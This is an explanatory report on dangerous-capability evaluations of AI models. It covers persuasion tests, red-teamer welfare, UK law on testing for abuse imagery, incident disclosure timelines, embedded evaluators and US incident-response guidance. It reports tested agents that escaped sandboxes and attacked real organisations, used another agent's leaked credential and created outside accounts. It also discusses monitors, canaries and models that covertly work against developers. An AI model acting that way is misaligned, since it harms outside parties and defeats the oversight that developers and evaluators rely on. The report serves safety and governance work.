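In ARC Evals' phishing test, the researchers planned to write the target's replies themselves, but a language model can play the target thousands of times. Testers give a second model a description of a person, such as a 58-year-old tenant who opposes a new tax, and ask it to rate its agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The harness then passes messages between the two models. Afterwards the simulated person rates the statement again, without the tested model seeing the rating, and the change measures persuasion. To test manipulation, testers can give the simulated person some money or a secret to protect and count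 how often the tested model obtains it.

When a model plays the person being persuaded, no human has to hear the arguments, so testers can try subjects that would be unethical to test on people, such as persuading a patient to stop taking medicine. But the result only shows how one model responds to another. A model playing a voter may be more agreeable than a real voter, or harder to mislead because its training covered more facts. It also can't lose money or get bored, as a real voter could.

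### How persuasive models are with real people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation with either a person or an AI model that argued for it. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

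The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the proposals and did an average of eight hours of paid research. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
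| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

In a follow-up, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind. The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and started within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to roughly a debater's message length and speed. These limits cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the researchers think the volume of claims explains much of the AI's advantage.

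The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The findings apply only to typed conversations between strangers, with people who had signed up for paid research.

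### Checking simulated participants against people

Testers can use results like these to check whether simulated participants behave like real ones. They would give the simulated participants the same proposals and starting opinions, run the same conversations, and see whether the AI still had an advantage and whether limiting its messages removed that advantage.

Accuracy would be a harder check of simulated participants. Real participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. If simulated participants recognised the false claims, the test would underestimate how well a dishonest persuader does with the public.

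Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that before relying on any safe stand-in task, testers should show that it predicts results on similar tasks, for example with an *R*² above 0.25 on new data. *R*² is the share of the variation in results that the prediction accounts for, and 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. This is a low threshold, but it is hard to tell whether a simulation has met it when there are few results to compare. If testers compared simulated and real participants across 13 kinds of persuader and found a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about –0.07 to 0.82, so the simulation could predict real results very well or not at all.

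A high correlation with the human results would not be enough either, because a simulation that doubled every effect would correlate perfectly with them and still make every model look twice as persuasive as it is. Testers therefore need to compare the size of the effects as well as their order. They also need to check behaviour separately, because a simulated person who promises to donate gives up nothing, and because AI's effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated in earlier work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues.

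Even a simulation that has matched human results may be inaccurate for a new model. If the new model uses arguments that sway other models more than they sway people, its simulated score will be too high.

Testers could instead use fewer real people and accept a wider margin of error. In the donation experiment, the AI's lead over the canvassers was 14.7 pence, with a 95% interval of 11.3 to 18.1. With a tenth of the participants, the interval would have been about 4 to 25 pence, which would still show that the AI was ahead. The lead over elite debaters was smaller, and an experiment a tenth the size could easily have missed it. A sensible approach is to screen models with simulated participants, then run a small human trial on a harmless topic to check any model that scores unusually high.

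### Consent, stopping and debriefing

All participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments gave informed consent, and reviewers at Oxford and UK AISI approved the research. But the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. This kept opinions about AI from influencing the comparison, but it also meant someone who would have objected to being persuaded by a machine couldn't act on that objection.

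Participants could end the conversation after the second exchange, and the software ended it if either side was inactive for four minutes. Being able to leave protects people who are upset or uncomfortable, but it does much less for people who are being misled, because they have to notice first. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied.

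Early exits can also distort the result, because if people who dislike being persuaded leave before the final question, those who remain will seem easier to persuade. In the first two experiments, fewer people dropped out of the AI and control conversations than the human ones, so the researchers calculated how much this could have changed the comparison. The AI was still more persuasive under the least favourable assumptions.

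Software could check each claim before the participant sees it. Hackenburg and colleagues have already used an automated fact-checker to count accurate and inaccurate claims. Checking during the conversation would protect participants better, but it would slow the model and remove some of its claims. Since the AI's advantage seems to come from making many claims quickly, the safer test would probably produce a lower score.

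When researchers withhold information from participants, they usually debrief them afterwards by explaining what they did. After a persuasion test, they should tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI and correct the false claims. A general warning that some claims were false would probably help little, since participants could not tell which ones. The timing is difficult, however. Many participants took part in several conversations, and telling them the truth after the first would have affected the rest. A debriefing that fully reversed the persuasion would also prevent testers from measuring how long the effect lasts. If being persuaded on the subject could lead someone to make a harmful decision, testers should correct the claims at once and give up the later measurement.

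UK AISI does not allow researchers to share the transcripts with third parties, because they often contain personal data and because transcripts labelled with how well the persuasion worked could help someone train a more persuasive model. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 examples and the data behind their results, so outsiders can repeat the statistical analysis but can't read most of the conversations.

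### What is known about distress among testers

There is little direct evidence about how testing for harmful material affects the people who do it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* cites interviews by Zhang et al., a different team from the one behind the biology trial. Red-teamers described guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and a constant sense of being on guard, and they felt worse about themselves as they got better at the work. Two other testers, Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, wrote in the *Boston Globe* that the job took "a deep emotional toll". But when Anthropic measured the wellbeing of its own red-teamers, it found that they felt positive about their tasks.

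These findings are compatible. Interviews can show that some testers suffer, but they are a poor way to estimate how many. Anthropic's testers may also have had milder material or better conditions than the interviewees.

The rest of the evidence comes from other jobs, each of which resembles only part of a red-teamer's. A survey of 188 content moderators found more distress among those who saw disturbing content more often. Actors who played depressed or dying patients for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms in daily life.

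An experiment on obedience comes closer, because the participants knew that their victim was not real. Researchers asked them to give electric shocks to a virtual learner when she answered questions wrongly. The participants showed physical signs of stress even when she communicated only in text, and stronger signs when they could see and hear her. This supports the idea that mistreating a simulated person can be stressful, but it doesn't show that months of such work cause lasting illness.

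Working remotely may make the problem worse, because a tester at home has no colleague nearby to notice a change in behaviour. Many red-teamers are contractors without health benefits, and confidentiality agreements may discourage them from talking about the work. *When Testing AI Tests Us* suggests that they use a separate computer profile for testing and meet online to discuss how the work affects them. It also suggests giving each person a variety of projects and employing staff who know the job well enough to recognise distress. These precautions are reasonable, but the paper takes them from actors, therapists and other professions, so their benefit to AI testers is still uncertain.

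### Reducing what staff have to see

With automated prompting, people don't have to role-play. They only set the goals, and one model writes requests to the model under test, adjusting each request based on the earlier replies. A classifier, a program that sorts outputs into categories, can then flag harmful replies. It makes the same kinds of errors as other automated scorers, so people still have to check a sample.

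Suppose a test produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are harmful. A person who read every output would see all 500. Now suppose a classifier flags 475 of the harmful outputs and 190 harmless ones. Reviewers who read a random 100 of the flagged outputs would see about 71 harmful ones and learn that roughly seven in ten flags are correct.

Reviewers also need to look for harmful outputs that the classifier missed. This takes time but exposes them to little distressing material, because only 25 of the 9,335 cleared outputs are harmful, or about three in every 1,000. To limit distress, reviewers should therefore read few flagged outputs and many cleared ones.

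Testers can also blur images, remove the colour, or withhold the output and show only the classifier's label. A reviewer can often recognise an injury in a blurred picture but may miss a detail that determines how serious the failure is. Text is harder to obscure, because a reviewer has to read it to judge it. A model-written summary is less vivid but may leave out the most harmful part. To address this, testers can show the obscured version first and let the reviewer reveal the original only when the decision depends on it.

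| Method | Exposure it reduces | What testers may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Automated prompting | Playing the part of an abuser or criminal | Problems that only someone with relevant experience would think to look for |
| Machine classification | Reading or viewing every output | Harmful outputs the classifier does not recognise |
| Blurred or withheld output | The most vivid details | Details that determine how serious an output is |
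| Small human samples | The number of harmful outputs people see | Rare problems and precise estimates |

A limit on each person's exposure would help only if testers track how much each person has seen. Some conflict journalists think of traumatic material as radiation, whose effect depends on the dose. Software could count the severe items each reviewer has seen and assign further ones to somebody else once a reviewer reaches the limit. This protects individuals by spreading the exposure across more people, so it works best after automation has reduced the total.

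### What automated and human testers find

Automated testers can make far more attempts than people, but a large set of harmful outputs may contain the same problem many times. *When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that red-teaming still depends largely on people who use their own experience to anticipate harms. It quotes a participant at a 2023 public event who got more interesting results that way. For example, someone who has been harassed may know about coded insults that a general-purpose model would not test.

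This is a good reason to expect human testers to find different problems, but the paper dates from April 2025 and does not measure the difference. Automated testers have probably improved since then because the models that run them have become more capable.

A fair comparison has to measure quantity and variety separately. Suppose software finds 500 harmful outputs in 10,000 attempts, with 480 of one kind and five of each of four other kinds. People find 20 in 200 attempts, two of each of ten kinds. The software found 25 times as many harmful outputs, but people found twice as many kinds and succeeded twice as often per attempt.

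Testers can measure variety as the effective number of kinds of harmful output, 1/Σ*pᵢ*², where *pᵢ* is the share of harmful outputs that belong to kind *i*. This number is about 1.1 for the software and 10 for the people. Almost all of the software's large total comes from one problem. Testers can still use that total to estimate how often the problem occurs or to check whether a repair worked, but they learn little from it about what else might go wrong.

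The measure depends on how someone sorts the outputs. If the model that wrote the requests also defines the categories, it may overlook the same harms at both stages. Testers should also compare the methods at equal cost, since 10,000 automated attempts may be cheaper than 200 human ones. They should report how much harmful material people saw with each method.

The two methods work well together. People with different backgrounds can suggest harms to look for, software can test many variations of each, and people can review a small selection of the results. This way, people contribute most of the ideas without having to see most of the harmful material.

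### When the law restricts who may test

Tests for child sexual abuse material must do more than protect staff from distress, because producing the output can be a crime. According to UK AISI, the ban on creating or possessing this material has prevented developers and child protection organisations from testing directly whether a model can generate it. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes companies as either legally blocked from such testing or at significant legal risk. Automation probably does not solve this, because the illegal image is still created even if staff never see it.

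Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence would cover testing whether a model can create prohibited material, or investigating whether somebody has made or adapted the model for that purpose. Parliament has to approve the regulations, and the Secretary of State then has to authorise each tester. Without both, a developer that generates illegal images in a test has no defence under this section.

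The regulations may set conditions and fees, let the government withdraw an authorisation, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. UK AISI expects the government to authorise only a few organisations. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gives AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that deals with online abuse images, as examples of such organisations. The charity's reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025.

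The defence can also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. The minister Lord Hanson explains in a letter that the defence extends beyond pictures because testers may need to find out whether a model gives advice on grooming children.

Section 72 of the Act also affects elicitation. It makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a program for creating child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The section was not yet in force in August 2026. Testers who retrained a model to find the worst it could do might commit this offence, so the Act lists it among the offences the testing defence can cover.

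Without authorisation, developers have to use indirect tests. They can search the training data for known abuse images, check whether safeguards block a request before the model generates anything, or test related abilities with lawful material. None of these establishes whether a model can produce illegal images. A model trained without such images may still be able to produce them by combining things it learned separately. A blocked request shows that the safeguards worked in that case, but somebody may find another wording or remove the safeguards. Success with lawful material suggests that the model has some of the necessary abilities, but does not show how often or how realistically it could produce illegal images.

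Indirect tests also make it hard to confirm that a fix has worked. A developer may see that its product refuses more requests, but can't measure how much less capable the underlying model has become. Authorised testers could compare the model before and after the change, but they could not rule out that someone with more time or a better retraining method would succeed where they had failed.

Section 111 permits testing but does not require it. The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery* reports that the NSPCC, a British children's charity, supports the government's approach but wants testing to be mandatory. Under a voluntary system, the most careful developers are probably the most likely to apply, so the models that most need testing may never be tested.

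## Who is responsible when a test is run at a distance

British law will name the organisations that may test for child abuse images. In most other dangerous capability evaluations, the organisations involved divide responsibility among themselves, usually by contract, and a check may never happen if none of them has agreed to do it.

### Who can see a run and who can stop it

A typical outside test involves a developer that supplies the model, an evaluator that designs and scores the tasks, a supplier that builds the simulated network, and a cloud provider that rents out the machines. One company may have several of these roles. Irregular, for example, designed its tests and also ran the environment. An agent may also affect outsiders who have no part in the test. The exact division depends on the contracts, but it usually looks something like this:

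| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | Records it may hold | Whom it can notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts and replies passing through its servers | The model's replies | Its own transcripts | The evaluator, and outsiders it can identify |
| Evaluator | The task, transcript and score | The run | Transcripts and scores | Each developer whose model it tested |
| Environment supplier | The sandbox's settings and traffic | The sandbox and its connections | Settings and network logs | Every customer that used the environment |
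| Cloud provider | The machines and the traffic leaving them | Machines and accounts | Account and traffic records | Its own customer |
| Affected outsider | Effects on its own systems | Access to its own systems | Its own logs | The public, or the tester if it can work out who that is |

Stopping a run completely may require more than one party. If the developer refuses further requests, the agent can't choose new actions, but a program it has already started in the sandbox may keep running. Shutting down the sandbox ends that program.

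The evidence can also be split between developers. OpenAI reports that in UK AISI's July test, its model used a credential that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. Each developer's transcripts would have shown only its own agent's part, but UK AISI had run both models and could put the two parts together.

In August, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, assesses requests for internet access, and sets expectations for isolation, monitoring, stopping and notification. The length of this list suggests that the earlier arrangements left a lot unsettled.

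### From the first break-in to the public reports

The break-ins during Irregular's tests show how slowly information can pass between these parties. The table follows the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 and the related one at OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents takes place | – |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic finds the incidents in its transcripts | About three months |
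| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations | 3 days |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI | 2 days |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account | 1 day |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account | 5 days |

Nobody knew what had happened for more than nine-tenths of the time between the first incident and the first publication. The delay arose at the boundary between Irregular's responsibilities and Anthropic's. Irregular could have found the open connection by testing its environment, and Anthropic could have found the attacks by reading its transcripts, but neither did so in time. The schedule probably contributed. Irregular says a typical evaluation involves at least thousands of simulations and has a turnaround of 48–72 hours, which leaves little time to compare assumptions about the setup or read the transcripts.

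Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations three days after its discovery. It may have needed that time to confirm whose systems the models had entered. Irregular then took two days to notify OpenAI, perhaps because it had to find out which other customers' runs had the same fault.

OpenAI published six days after receiving Irregular's notice. Irregular waited until all the relevant customers had commented publicly. Waiting respected the customers' disclosure processes, but it delayed an explanation from the company best placed to connect the incidents. Google did not confirm its incidents until September, about four months after they happened.

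UK AISI contained its July incident within an hour of the alarm but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, six days later. It published the next day. A developer could use an early warning to check its own tests for similar behaviour, even while the evaluator is still investigating.

Sending a short first notice, then a fuller report, would avoid much of this delay. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes a related distinction between formal reports to an authority and continuous sharing of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. Irregular now says organisations should agree beforehand how to share evidence such as transcripts.

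### Remote access and work on the developer's premises

Outside evaluators usually connect to a model remotely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that evaluators need: access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal activity, and white-box access includes the ability to retrain it.

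The paper proposes deeper access when more is at stake. Black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capabilities calls for grey-box access and substantial information. White-box access is most useful when the decision to release a model depends on the result. Time can matter as much as depth of access, because evaluators need it to design new tests and fix faulty ones. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

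A developer can sometimes give evaluators deep access remotely, by letting them examine some of a model's internals through a controlled interface without giving them the model itself. But remote evaluators see only what the developer has made available. Evaluators on site can learn about records they would not have known to request, and can ask the staff what those records mean.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, which works inside a developer, but its argument about timing is still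 strong.

Working on site probably helps less with measuring a dangerous capability than with checking the developer's own monitoring or investigating whether the model deliberately underperformed. A remote evaluator with enough time, a large token budget and a model without safeguards can find out whether the model can break into a simulated network.

Security is the main argument for limiting access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven risks, including theft of the model, stolen credentials and access that continues after the evaluation ends. It assigns the precautions to the developer, the evaluator or both. Google supported the project, which drew on workshops held in late 2025. The seven risks do not include an agent attacking people outside the test, so a developer and evaluator could follow the framework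 closely and still leave those people unprotected.

Working on site keeps more of the data on the developer's systems but does not remove the security risk. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Temporary accounts, document rooms and records of who opened which file can reduce this risk, but they take up staff time.

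Working on site can also weaken independence. A remote evaluator can use its own tools and keep its own records, although it still depends on the developer to provide the right version of the model. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident from OpenAI's offices, using transcripts and computing that OpenAI provided. METR could examine far more evidence than a remote tester normally sees, but it relied on the company under investigation to supply it.

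On-site work is slow to arrange but can be quick once it begins. METR needed six days at OpenAI for its review. OpenAI announced its first agreements for embedded evaluators about nine weeks after pledging them in September.

### What followed the September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same. Six days later, AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter called for evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also called for developers to use several organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differed.

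Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR staff had begun receiving employee-like access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six people would have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team. METR will publish its conclusions, and Anthropic can require it to remove information only in narrow, predefined categories.

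OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work. Apollo Research and Transluce give more details of their own projects in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Scale | Main limit |
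|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people | No user data, legal material or details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | Two planned assessments | The first phase covers one training run |
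| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks on site | Only tests done after the main training |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Embedded researchers | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The OpenAI projects concern alignment and safeguards more than dangerous capabilities. They may show whether OpenAI's supervision works, but they don't replace outside tests of what an attacker could do with a model. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, whose expertise is more relevant to the biological tests.

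Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. The terms support his argument. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can also withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. An ordinary OpenAI researcher would probably face fewer restrictions.

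Apollo did secure a useful protection, the right to explain publicly the limits on its work and how any removed information affects its conclusions. It can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that evidence was missing even if they could not judge the finding.

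Commercial ties between evaluators and AI companies can also create conflicts of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. The joint group conflicts with the open letter's condition on other business. ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* relays a report that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire remained independent, but an evaluator that might want such an offer has a reason to avoid offending the company it evaluates.

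Employees' willingness to speak matters as much as formal access. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, staff who fear dismissal may tell evaluators less.

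Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer, and warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't affect decisions. None of the agreements guarantees that findings will affect decisions. Even a very capable evaluator inside Anthropic in April could have read the transcripts of the Irregular tests without being able to inspect Irregular's network settings.

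### The October 2026 US guidance

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026, contains ten practices for preparing for incidents and responding to them. It is meant for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision. NIST develops technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA works on cyber defence. The document uses "super intelligence" where most people would say AI because an executive order told federal agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

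The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The definition can include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced. An attack on a real company during an Irregular test would therefore probably count as a control incident, even though the testers had told the model to attack a simulated company.

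The definitions do not make clear who the operator is when one company supplies the model, another runs the test and a third hosts it. Each company could reasonably assume that another would carry out a given practice. A contract can prevent this by assigning every practice to a named party.

In preparation, testers should give each agent only the access its task requires, use each environment once where possible, restrict communication between agents, and tell agents plainly what is in scope. Single-use environments would have removed files left in the sandbox during UK AISI's July test, but not the accounts that agents had created on outside services. According to National Law Review, senior leaders should also be satisfied with a written risk assessment before a test starts, although one assessment can cover many runs.

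The agencies recommend that both people and AI systems attack the monitors to find weaknesses before testers rely on them. They also recommend canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches something outside its limits. A canary works without any judgement of the agent's intent, but only if the agent touches it.

Testers should write the shutdown rules before a run. The Vanguard USA reports that the rules should cover monitor outages and tampering as well as harmful actions. Software should stop the affected run automatically and pause similar agents.

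The evidence to preserve after an incident includes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the test environment, network logs and any actions that the controls rejected. An outside evaluator usually does not have the weights, so the developer has to preserve them. People should verify the important facts, and a model from a different family should also check them. METR's investigation at OpenAI probably would not have met that standard, because it relied heavily on one of the models involved.

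Before restarting, testers should rebuild the affected systems and check that the new controls would have caught the incident. One way to check is to replay the incident, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident. Testers should also record what risk remains.

The reporting practices cover every organisation whose systems an agent compromised, even if the agent only used them to reach another target. Testers should give timelines and transcripts to the affected parties' responders, and share lessons with other developers and suppliers. Outsiders also need a way to report problems, because they may notice an incident before the tester does. The agencies ask for reports of near-misses and, where appropriate, public disclosure as early as feasible.

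All ten practices are voluntary, although existing legal duties to report incidents still apply. According to National Law Review, the practices will probably become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. That benchmark may matter soon, since California sued OpenAI in November over incidents that the state says showed a loss of control. Congress is also considering a bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

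The practices draw on long experience with ordinary cybersecurity and on NIST's own tests of AI models, but they are new as a set, and their effect on incidents during AI testing is unproven. The agencies list severity scores and ways to use AI to test the security of critical systems as future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from participants at a NIST workshop that agents' failures may develop faster than people can respond. If so, automatic shutdown probably matters more than a detailed plan for calling staff, and testers should practise it before depending on it.

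### A record of how each run was set up

When a tester finds a fault months after a run, it has to work out which results the fault affected. SC Media published a proposal that would make this much easier. For every run, the evaluator would record the date, the version of the environment, whether customers shared that environment, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets, the model, its safeguards, and where the evidence is kept.

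The proposal would give customers two contractual rights. The evaluator would have to notify them whenever it found a serious fault in an environment they had used, even if it found the fault during someone else's test. They could also ask the evaluator to check which of their past runs were affected. Under such a contract, Irregular would have had to tell its other customers about the open connection before anyone had found an attack in their transcripts.

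Suppose an evaluator has completed 20,000 runs and later finds that one version of its environment had an open connection. If the records show that 600 runs used that version, reviewers can read those in 100 hours, at ten minutes each, instead of spending about 3,300 hours reading all 20,000. The evaluator can then repeat the affected runs or report the score without them.

The record has to describe what the sandbox could actually reach. If Irregular's record had only copied the instructions given to the models, it would have shown that they had no internet access. A short automatic connection test at the start of each run would be more reliable. The record should also include the date when a fictional company name was last checked against real ones, since someone may register the name later.

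At five kilobytes each, records for the 141,006 cyber runs that Anthropic searched would take up only about 0.7 gigabytes. A ten-second connection test before every run would add about 390 hours of machine time, spread across many machines. Connecting the records to older systems would probably take more work, especially if different teams manage the tests and the machines. Transcripts take far more storage, and evaluators would have to keep them long enough to be useful. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so deleting transcripts after 90 days would have destroyed the evidence.

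A more serious objection is that a full record could reveal confidential information, such as an unreleased model, its disabled safeguards or the contents of a secret test. SC Media's proposal does not require evaluators to show customers one another's information, so an evaluator could keep the full records and tell each customer only which of its own runs were affected. This limits disclosure, but customers must trust the evaluator to report the effects of its own mistake accurately. An independent auditor could check a sample of the records under a confidentiality agreement.

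The proposal is a commentary rather than a tested standard, but others have identified the same gap. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at NIST's May workshop wanted stronger contract terms on notification and detailed records of supporting infrastructure and outside suppliers. Irregular also plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and agreeing on it with customers. NIST intends to examine its guidance on logs, but customers can already ask for these records and rights in their next contract.
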